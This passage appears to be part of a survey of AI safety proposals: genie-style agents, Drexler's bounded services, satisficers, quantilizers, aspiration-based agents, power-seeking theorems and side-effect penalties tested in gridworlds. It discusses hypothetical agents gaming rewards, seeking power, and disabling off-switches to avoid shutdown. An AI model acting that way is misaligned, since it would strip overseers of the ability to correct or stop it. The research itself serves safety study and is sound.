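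Some of Yudkowsky's other cases are harder to dismiss. In one, a person can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The guess was reasonable given the data, but to the person it is a ridiculous error. Yudkowsky thinks some questions about values will be like the tenth barrel, in that an AI won't be able to settle them by extrapolating from earlier answers, however skilled it is.

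Small errors might also add up. Suppose that in each round of orders, the user has an independent 1% chance of raising a vital objection. Silence is the most likely response in any one round, so an AI that always acts on the most likely response will never act on the objection. Over a hundred rounds, a real user would have raised it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The AI could avoid this failure by sampling its predicted responses in proportion to their probabilities, but only if it had estimated the 1% correctly.

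Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a genie has to know about its user. Christiano doubts that an AI can carry out instructions safely without being able to predict what its user would call a harm. Yudkowsky replies that a cautious genie asked for a burrito could make one while avoiding needless side effects and reporting any large ones, without knowing what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thinks this is plausibly a lot easier than fully predicting people, though still not easy. Christiano is sceptical. In comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, he says he would start by having the AI learn such limits from human judgement. For example, people would reject a plan to paint cars that had huge side effects, and the AI could learn from that to avoid them.

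By the end they more or less agree on the weaker claim, as long as a good prediction means one that is correct, not just reasonable given past data. They still disagree about how well the AIs people should build will predict their users at critical moments. Yudkowsky expects these AIs not to predict well enough, so he would keep people involved. Asking therefore makes the AI safer only where it would have guessed wrong. One compromise is for the AI to guess the answers to routine questions and ask about unfamiliar or irreversible steps, but then it has to recognize such a step, like the tenth barrel, when it reaches one.

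### Services in place of one agent

Yudkowsky and Christiano are both discussing a single AI that takes on whatever its user needs. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes spreading the work over many AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His best example, machine translation, shows that limiting what an AI tries to do doesn't require limiting what it knows. To translate really well, a system needs to know about chemistry, sport, history and people's motives, and there is no natural limit to what might be useful, but its task is still only to translate the text.

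Nobody has to formally define translation, either. The training examples, the measure of success and the resource limits together determine the task. In the cauldron example, by contrast, someone had to write down U and the decision rule, and what they wrote caused the trouble.

A translation system has nothing to gain from preserving itself or acquiring resources, and Drexler argues that pursuing such instrumental goals would make a bounded service worse at its job. If he is right, no level of intelligence is enough by itself to make an AI seek power.

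Together, such services could do everything that people want from a general agent. Developing new services can itself be a service. Drexler points out that AI research already consists of separate jobs, such as designing chips, searching for better network architectures and building benchmarks, and he sees no need for a self-improving agent. In his proposal, models trained on news, fiction, court records and the like could predict what people would approve of, and the systems would still consult people when the advice was worth the trouble of asking. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because speed matters less in strategy than in tactics and people can evaluate the advice they get.

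Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. Developers now adapt general language models to many specialized roles, which supports his view that broad knowledge can serve a narrow job. But a translation is finished when the text is produced, whereas painting every car on Earth requires acting in the world for months. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act, and he recommends research on how to define bounded tasks for agents that maximize utility, since the cauldron problem remains for those agents.

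A collection of bounded services can still serve an unbounded purpose. Drexler thinks it would be natural for the organizations that use AI services to pursue resources and their own survival, and he warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations use a broad understanding of people to pursue profit without constraint. A planning service might finish every job on time and stay within its computing limit while working for an owner with unlimited ambitions.

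## Agents that settle for good enough

A broomstick that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of filling the cauldron is a satisficer. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word to the study of decisions in the 1950s. He argued that creatures with limited knowledge and brainpower look for an option that meets their needs because they usually can't find the best one.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether it is rational to settle for less than the best. Philip Pettit argued that it isn't when a better option is known to be available, because the fact that an option is good enough is a reason to take it, but not a reason to take it over something better. David Schmidtz defended satisficing as a way for people with many goals to divide their time. Someone looking for a house might decide to take the first one that meets certain standards, and then turn to other goals. The two positions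 are largely compatible, since Pettit's is about choosing between known options and Schmidtz's is about when to stop looking. But Schmidtz's house-hunter has other goals that compete for time, while an AI given only a threshold does not.

### Three rules for a hundred paperclips

Let U be the number of paperclips an AI makes, and suppose its designer thinks that 100 is plenty. There are at least three ways to write this down:

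- Accept any policy π for which E[U | π] ≥ 100.
- Maximize E[min(U, 100)], so that paperclips beyond the hundredth add nothing.
- Maximize P(U ≥ 100), the probability of making at least 100.

These rules look similar, but each of them selects a different plan from the following three.

| Plan | Expected number | Expected number, capped at 100 | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a machine that makes 100 with probability 98% and otherwise none | 98 | 98 | 98% |
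| Make 99 by hand, for certain | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Take a one-in-a-billion gamble on a trillion, and otherwise get none | 1,000 | 0.0000001 | one in a billion |

The first rule allows only the gamble, which will almost certainly produce nothing. The second selects the 99 handmade paperclips, and the third selects the machine. If the designer lowers the first rule's threshold to 95, all three plans pass, and the rule doesn't determine which one the agent picks.

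The cap removes the incentive to pursue enormous values of U, but an AI following the second or third rule still maximizes something. If U can only be 0 or 1, as with the cauldron, and the cap and threshold are both 1, both rules are equivalent to maximizing E[U], the rule that kept the broomstick working.

### What a threshold leaves open

The first rule avoids that problem but, as with the flooded workshop, it doesn't rank the plans that pass. People usually imagine that a satisficer will do the minimum, but nobody has told the AI what counts as a minimum.

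A satisficer is harder to analyse than a maximizer because its choice depends on details of its program, such as the order in which it considers plans, whereas we can sometimes work out what a maximizer's best plan looks like from the problem alone. One plan that the satisficer accepts as good enough may be to turn itself into a maximizer. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that maximizing can also arise on a smaller scale inside the program, because taking the highest-ranking solution is often just as easy as taking any high-ranking one.

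Penalizing plans for the time and effort they take the AI would determine which one it picks. But the outcome would then depend on whether the list of penalties is complete, and flooding the workshop might take the AI very little time.

Arbital proposes something stronger than a threshold, a mild optimizer that puts only moderate pressure on whatever it is optimizing. This would also help when a safety measure is flawed. An AI that tries as hard as it can to reduce its measured side effects will search for strange ways to lower the twentieth decimal place, and may find a loophole. A mild optimizer would get the number fairly low and stop.

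### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way for an agent to settle for good enough in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her agent needs a base distribution γ that gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, takes them from the top until their probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. With this example of γ and q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do.

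An action in the top share has probability γ(a)/q, and an action below it has probability 0. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that covers the boundary case.

The safety guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm done by action a that the utility function leaves out, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses a. Then

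Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a person would cause a particular disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will cause it with probability at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is. A maximizer has no such guarantee, because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which might be the disastrous one.

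MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. If an adversary chose where the hidden harm lies, they would put it on the action whose probability the agent had raised most relative to γ. To keep the expected harm within 1/q times the base level, the agent therefore can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. The best it can do within that limit is to multiply the probability of its favourite action by 1/q, then that of its second favourite, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

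*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward used in training also depends on something irrelevant, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks fine on typical output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But an optimizer picks the rare third answer, which has the highest reward and the lowest quality.

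A quantilizer with q = 0.25 would give the third answer 8% of the time and the best answer 92% of the time, for an average quality of 0.86, compared with about 0.74 for the original model and 0.4 for the optimizer. But with q = 0.02, the quantilizer always picks the third answer, as the optimizer does. So q has to be small enough to improve on the base distribution and large enough not to concentrate on its rare mistakes, and the designer may not know where those mistakes are.

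Such an agent is also limited in what it can achieve. If people have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantilizer that reliably finds it needs a q of about one in a billion, and its guarantee then allows hidden harms to become a billion times as likely. Arbital raises a similar concern that, in the long run, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of a very good future if that future is improbable given how things stand.

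### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. You will probably be fine without inspecting any of them. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If 5% of the apples are rotten and q = 0.01, the guarantee is vacuous, because the upper bound on the chance of picking a rotten one is 500%.

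Human behaviour is an obvious candidate for a base distribution, but people's ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody foresees. *When to use quantilization* suggests viewing a fully general, autonomous task this way, since the effects of an action might spread through the whole future light cone. The proof above requires c(a) ≥ 0, meaning the omitted effects are never good. Suppose instead that half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. These cancel on average, so imitating people looks safe. But if the utility function is slightly higher for the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose from that half every time.

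Carey works out what an agent can guarantee in each case. Let true performance be U + I, where U is the reward the designer wrote down and I is everything the designer left out, and suppose the human demonstrations lose at most k on average through I. If I is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected U minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The same holds, with a slightly different formula, if I can be positive but has a known upper limit. If I has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain optimization. If I has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

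Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If a quantilizer makes a thousand decisions, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. For a person with a one-in-a-million chance each time, it is 0.1%. The quantilizer's risk is not very reassuring, even though it is still within the hundredfold bound.

The bound can fail if the harm of one action depends on what else the agent does. For example, a disaster might require two steps, such as copying a password and later using it. If a person would take each step with an independent probability of one in a thousand, the disaster has a probability of one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.01 might take each step with a probability of one in ten, which makes the probability of disaster one in a hundred, or 10,000 times as high. With n steps,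 the factor can be as large as 1/qⁿ.

The agent could avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans. The factor is then 1/q again, if the designer has a trustworthy distribution over complete plans. But SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig on agents that don't maximize, points out that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of world states, so an agent can't look through many of them in a complex environment.

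### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the obvious score rewards the wrong behaviour. In Mountain Car, the agent got points for being further to the right, although the goal was to reach the finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot got points for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In Video Pinball, the agent could earn a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The demonstrations were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games played by people, respectively. Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the recordings with the best scores.

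Agents that maximized the score exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than an agent that imitated all the recordings, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory provided a guarantee only in Pinball. These results suggest that most of the safety came from copying people, and that selecting which people to copy helped only sometimes. The trained agents also only approximate a true quantilizer, which may explain part of the gap between theory and practice.

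Developers already commonly do something close to quantilization with language models when they sample k answers and keep the one with the highest score. A given answer is at most k times as likely to appear among k samples as in a single sample, so k = 100 gives the same hundredfold bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The model is the base distribution, which is reasonable if its unfiltered answers are rarely dangerous.

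Training a model hard on a reward has no comparable limit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that direct optimization reliably raised the visible reward, while performance on a hidden safety measure failed to improve and sometimes got worse. This is a good reason to consider optimizing less. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that making an agent optimize less strongly would greatly reduce its performance, because it would weaken all the agent's planning and not just the harmful parts. The paper therefore doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the loss. This is a forecast, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with how q works, since a guarantee that rules out most unusual actions also rules out most unusually good ones.

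### Aiming at a range

SatisfIA's agents have an "aspiration" instead of a minimum. An aspiration is a target value or range for the expected total of some quantity. An agent that aims for an expected total of 90 to 110 paperclips can't accept a plan with an expected total of a million.

Suppose an agent wants three apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take a bus, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three. If it walks, its expected number of apples can be anywhere from 3 to 6, depending on how likely it is to buy two packs instead of one. If it takes the bus, the range is 2 to 4. If it stays at home, it gets 0.

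The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, as close to the overall target as that action's range allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the overall target and one whose target is no lower, then randomizes between them so that the average is right.
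4. When it sees the result, it moves its target to the same relative position in the new state's range, and repeats the process.

Three apples is within the range for both walking and the bus, so the agent may choose either. Suppose it takes the bus. Its target of 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, so if it reaches the market, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, or 4.5. It then tosses a coin to choose between one pack and two. The expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, which matches the original target. SatisfIA proves that the expected total always matches the original target if the agent's model of the world is correct and that target is achievable.

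Only the average is guaranteed, though. If the agent takes the bus, it is equally likely to end up with no apples, three or six, even though it could have walked and bought exactly three. SatisfIA gives a more alarming example, in which an agent has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right expected temperature. The long-odds gamble also becomes acceptable again, because a one-in-ten-billion chance of a trillion paperclips has an expected value of exactly 100 paperclips.

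The hope is that such an agent can avoid plans like these. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a given quantity, but many hit a target. The designer can therefore use other criteria to choose among them, such as low variance or few side effects, without giving up the guarantee.

Good criteria are hard to find. SatisfIA considers an agent that needs 14 apples by the end of the week and can pick at most six a day. One criterion, meant to discourage extreme actions, was to keep the agent's target near the middle of the achievable range, but the agent picked the maximum on each of the first two days. Another was to keep each day's change moderate, and the agent did nothing for four days, then had to pick the maximum on the last two. With the criteria added together, it still picked six apples on the first day. The project attributes these results to the criteria covering only one step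 ahead, and suggests measures that take the future into account, such as how much disorder the agent could cause from a given state if it tried.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The quantities can also be the probabilities of events, so a designer could require at least a 95% chance that the cauldron is full and at most a 1% chance that the workshop floods. This improves on the 95% rule alone, but the designer still has to anticipate the flood.

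With d quantities, the agent first finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected results surround a point in the target region. It then mixes actions so that its target always stays within reach. In numerical tests on small, randomly generated worlds, the number of attempts needed to find the reference policies seemed to grow in proportion to d, so the method may be fast enough for problems with many quantities. The tests measured computing time, not safety. The method assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, and the guarantee requires the agent to know the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Dima and colleagues think that agents could learn the necessary values instead, and report encouraging preliminary results for a single quantity.

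### Do satisficers seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that one kind of satisficer tends to seek power even though it doesn't maximize. This satisficer considers every outcome it could bring about, discards those below a threshold, and picks one of the rest at random, with equal probability.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and the satisficer accepts any outcome that meets a threshold of 3. In two of the six cases, death has a utility of 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits meet the threshold, so it survives half the time. Death is therefore never more likely than survival, and the satisficer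 survives two-thirds of the time on average. A maximizer has the same average because it survives in four of the six cases.

The general theorem compares a finite set of outcomes A, which the agent can reach without gaining power, with a larger finite set B, which requires power. If B contains n copies of A, then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements make the satisficer favour B as make it favour A. B contains a copy of A if swapping the labels of some outcomes turns A into part of B while leaving the complete set of options unchanged. The result also holds for agents that minimize utility, for agents that sample k outcomes and keep the best, and for quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes.

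The reason is that power makes more outcomes possible, so an agent that picks its destination more or less at random will usually pick one that requires power. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that picks its movements at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with the difference between driving to a randomly chosen place and turning the steering wheel at random. The reasoning also doesn't apply to agents too weak to reach the relevant outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, most of the possible screens lie beyond the first room, but an early learning algorithm never got out of that room, whatever the reward for leaving.

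Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build AIs that seek power over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about maximizers, and expects many of the objections to carry over to its successors. One objection is that we can't learn how an actual agent will behave by counting the rearrangements of its utility function, since the agent acts on the utilities it has. We would need some reason to think that training could easily have produced the other rearrangements.

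Another objection concerns how we count outcomes. We could replace the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. The theorem then implies that most agents should want to go there. If so, Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and so wouldn't be drawn there, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want.

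This seems even more damaging for the satisficer than for the maximizer. Splitting "switched off" into a thousand equally good versions makes no difference to a maximizer that prefers something else, but a satisficer that finds all of them acceptable and picks uniformly among acceptable outcomes will now almost always choose to be switched off. How strongly the satisficer tends to seek power therefore depends partly on how its designers describe the world to it.

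The theorem still shows that a threshold is not enough to make an agent unambitious. It leaves open the case of a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from human behaviour, because that distribution isn't uniform and might make seizing power very unlikely. If it does, the 1/q bound applies to seizing power as it does to any other rare action, with the same exceptions for long sequences of choices and for harms that build up over several steps.

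## Penalties for changing the rest of the world

An impact penalty is meant to cover everything the broomstick's goal leaves out, such as the workshop floor, the furniture and the neighbours downstairs. Without one, designers who wanted to prevent a flood from harming these things would have to think of each one and add it to the goal.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write such an agent's utility function as

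U = u − μR.

Here u is the score on the task, such as filtering spam from one account, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ is the penalty for each unit of change. The task score has an upper bound that the AI can get close to fairly easily, but R is unbounded. If u lies between 0 and 1 and μ is 0.1, any plan with R above 10 has a total score below zero, so the AI would do better to stay idle. If u were unbounded, a big enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of damage.

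### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. The AI has to estimate what that world would be like, so that world must have some chance of being the real one. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare the probability of any event given that the signal arrives (X) with its probability given that the signal fails (¬X), however unlikely ¬X is. They would also seal the AI in a box, to hide whether it is running rather than to contain it. If people could tell, their reactions would count as part of the AI's impact.

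Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, since everything the AI does or fails to do rearranges particles throughout its future light cone. Small effects can also grow. In one example, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as a high impact, because many other small events could have swung the election. So they look for differences that someone could have predicted, and propose several ways to measure them.

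One is to take a list V of millions or billions of unrelated readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any complete set of readings v:

R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|.

The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of these readings. The readings don't have to be important or even well defined, but they can't include measurements like the AI's electricity consumption, which would reveal X directly. An AI that already controlled the world could set every instrument to its expected value, so the measure has to stop the AI before it gains that much control.

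Taking the maximum is a weakness. Suppose a million sets of readings are equally likely without the AI, and the AI makes a different million equally likely instead. No probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is tiny, even though the AI has guaranteed a world that would never have existed without it. Adding up all the differences would detect this change. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula might also work.

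Another measure of an AI's impact is how important it is to learn X, the fact that the AI was on. Suppose people care about the number of elephants alive in 2100. If learning X changes the expected number by ten, the AI matters little to elephants, but if it changes the expected number to zero, the AI matters a great deal. The measure, R, is the largest such difference across a big collection of utility functions, whatever other facts are already known. An AI could help choose the collection, which should roughly cover everything that people might value. Choosing it brings back some of the difficulty of describing human values, although including an unnecessary function does little harm beyond making the AI more cautious.

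A third measure is based on detection. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had very little impact. In this measure, a hypothetical ideal reasoner examines the world fifty years after X in random samples of increasing size. The penalty depends on the proportion of all the data the reasoner needs before the evidence favours either "the AI was on" or "it wasn't" by more than ten to one. A minute sample would be enough to detect an AI that has covered the Earth in factories, while detecting one that left few traces might take half of the data. As printed, the formula sets R equal to this proportion, which gives the AI that is harder to detect the higher penalty, so a designer would have to invert it.

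Nobody can calculate these quantities for the real world, so the AI would have to estimate them. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the AI might find a loophole they had missed. Choosing μ and getting such an AI to do anything useful are separate problems. Later researchers have mostly worked with penalties they could calculate exactly in very small worlds.

### Keeping options open

A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, collecting rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give their agent a score at each step of

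r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the board, s′ is the baseline state, d is a measure of how far apart the two are, and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight has to separate two kinds of damage. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase at the cost of a few extra steps, whereas an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Breaking the vase saves little time, so the penalty should outweigh the saving, but it shouldn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

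The obvious choice for d, whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, adds no penalty for further damage after one irreversible act. An agent that has to break an egg would then receive no extra penalty for destroying the kitchen.

Relative reachability counts how many *other* states the agent has put out of reach. Let Reach(x, y) be the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the probability that the agent can get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set S:

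d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(Reach(s′, y) − Reach(s, y), 0).

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at tasks instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be completely random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary task i if it took action a now and then devoted itself to that task, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is

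Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent divides this by the total it could get after doing nothing, ΣQᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from its ordinary reward. The idea is that actions that interfere with many tasks probably interfere with the one people really want. If a robot wrecks a factory's machines, it makes most uses of the factory harder, including uses the robot's designers never thought to mention.

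### A vase on six squares

Both penalties are easy to work out on a board with two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left and has to get to the top right, with a vase in the square between them. Entering that square breaks the vase. The robot gets 1 point for arriving and loses 0.1 for each step. Going straight through takes two steps and earns 0.8, while going round by the bottom row takes four and earns 0.6, so without either penalty the robot breaks the vase.

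A state consists of the robot's position and the vase's condition. The robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. With γ = 1, the robot can reach all 11 if the vase is whole, but only six if it is broken. Breaking the vase therefore carries a relative reachability penalty of (11 − 6)/11 = 5/11, and going round it carries none. If the penalty applies once, the robot goes round when 0.8 − 5β/11 is less than 0.6, which requires β > 0.44.

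In this example, AUP has three auxiliary tasks: get to the bottom left, get to the bottom right while the vase is whole, and get to the top right. A task's value is γⁿ if the robot is n steps from completing it, and 0 if it can't complete it. With γ = 0.99 and the division left out, the values are 0.990, 0.970 and 0.980 if the robot waits at the start, and 0.980, 0 and 0.990 if it walks into the vase. The differences add up to about 0.99, nearly all of it from the second task. For a step down to the bottom row, they add up to only 0.03. The total penalties for each route are as follows.

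| Route | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | AUP, γ = 0.99 | AUP, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase, two steps | 5/11 | 1.01 | 1.090 |
| Round the vase, four steps | 0 | 0.12 | 1.094 |

With γ = 0.99, the robot goes around the vase if λ is above about 0.22, but with γ = 0.9, no value of λ makes it do so. Every ordinary step brings the robot closer to some tasks and takes it further from others, and when γ is low, the penalties for these small changes add up to as much as the penalty for breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments, where a low γ amounted to a substantial penalty on movement.

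Relative reachability counts every state equally, so each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. Ignoring the robot's position, k vases have 2ᵏ combinations of whole and broken. Breaking the first vase puts half of these out of reach, the second another quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth. A robot that has already broken nine vases therefore has little reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people, which might help.

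### Blocking changes and undoing good work

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of measure. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues test it on a board with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. An agent with this baseline is penalized for that loss even though it didn't cause it, so it takes the sushi off the belt. In someone's home, the same agent would have a reason to stop people from eating.

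The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase soon breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized for every step in which the vase stays whole. If the penalty is one point a step and the episode lasts 20 steps, the agent loses about 18 points by rescuing the vase, but only two or three if it then puts the vase straight back on the belt. It keeps the 50 points either way, so it puts the vase back. Researchers call this offsetting. Armstrong and Levinstein also use a baseline in which the AI did nothing, so an AI that cured a patient could similarly reduce its penalty by making sure the patient died when they would have died without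 the cure.

Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting by using a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so putting it back would incur a new penalty. However, a stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. To catch such effects, the comparison can simulate further ahead, with the agent either acting once and then doing nothing, or doing nothing from the start.

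Doing nothing may be a poor baseline for measuring an agent's side effects. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would be worse.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem, in which an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. With simulation, the stepwise agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside with the door open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. An agent whose baseline runs from the start of the episode does have a reason, because the vase would still be whole if the agent had stayed at home. The paper therefore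 recommends the baseline that runs from the start of the episode, which is also the one that caused the offsetting.

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both cancel an effect of the agent's own actions and restore what would have happened without them. People want that when the effect was a side effect, but not when it was the purpose of the task, and neither baseline distinguishes the two cases.

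A separate question is whether to penalize gains in what the agent can do as well as losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, so that doing nothing leads to shutdown. If the agent hides or disables the switch, it can do more than in the baseline, so relative reachability gives no penalty. AUP penalizes the absolute change, so avoiding shutdown incurs a large penalty. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that AUP also penalizes the agent for making things better.

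### Tests from 2018 to 2020

The experiments on these penalties are now dated. They used small learning agents trained from scratch and are useful mainly for showing which design produces which mistake.

Turner and colleagues built five gridworlds, each with a different possible side effect: irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agents got 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points for the side effect. The auxiliary rewards were 30 random functions, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. "Pass" below means the best available outcome, which in the off-switch world is to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

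| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
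| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The theory predicts most of the failures. Another version of AUP, which looked only one step ahead, failed in the off-switch world because the agent could still disable the switch after one step of doing nothing. The penalty for disabling the switch was therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 1/(1 − γ), or 250. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to do one task is correlated with the ability to do others.

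Krakovna and colleagues compared all their combinations of baseline and measure, using 20 random seeds for each. They scored behaviour on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (desired). In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. In a world with a box to move, a penalty for being unable to return to the baseline state scored 0 with every baseline, because every way of moving the box was irreversible and the penalty didn't distinguish bad ways from worse ones. But for each penalty, they tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on the hidden measure of safe performance, which a designer who doesn't know what the side effects are can't do.

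The "future tasks" method of 2020 starts from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. While it works on its current task, the agent gets a bonus for still being able to reach randomly chosen goals. A plain bonus would make it steal the sushi, since some future goals involve sushi. So Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and make the bonus for each goal

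γ^max(n, n′),

where n and n′ are the numbers of steps that the real and the imaginary agent need to reach it. If the real agent is three steps away and the idle one is five, the bonus is γ⁵, so the real agent gains nothing from being ahead. If the idle agent could never reach the goal, the bonus is zero whatever the real agent does. They prove that in a deterministic world this gives the agent no reason to interfere with events except to complete its task.

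In tests of the future-tasks method, agents without a bonus caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box worlds, and two or three in puzzles where they had to collect coins and could get boxes stuck. A bonus for being able to return to the start helped only with the vase. The exact future-tasks method caused no side effects and didn't touch the sushi, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. A neural-network approximation handled that puzzle and caused about one side effect per episode instead of three. None of these worlds contained an off-switch. In deterministic worlds, the future-tasks method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it presumably shares that method's weakness in them.

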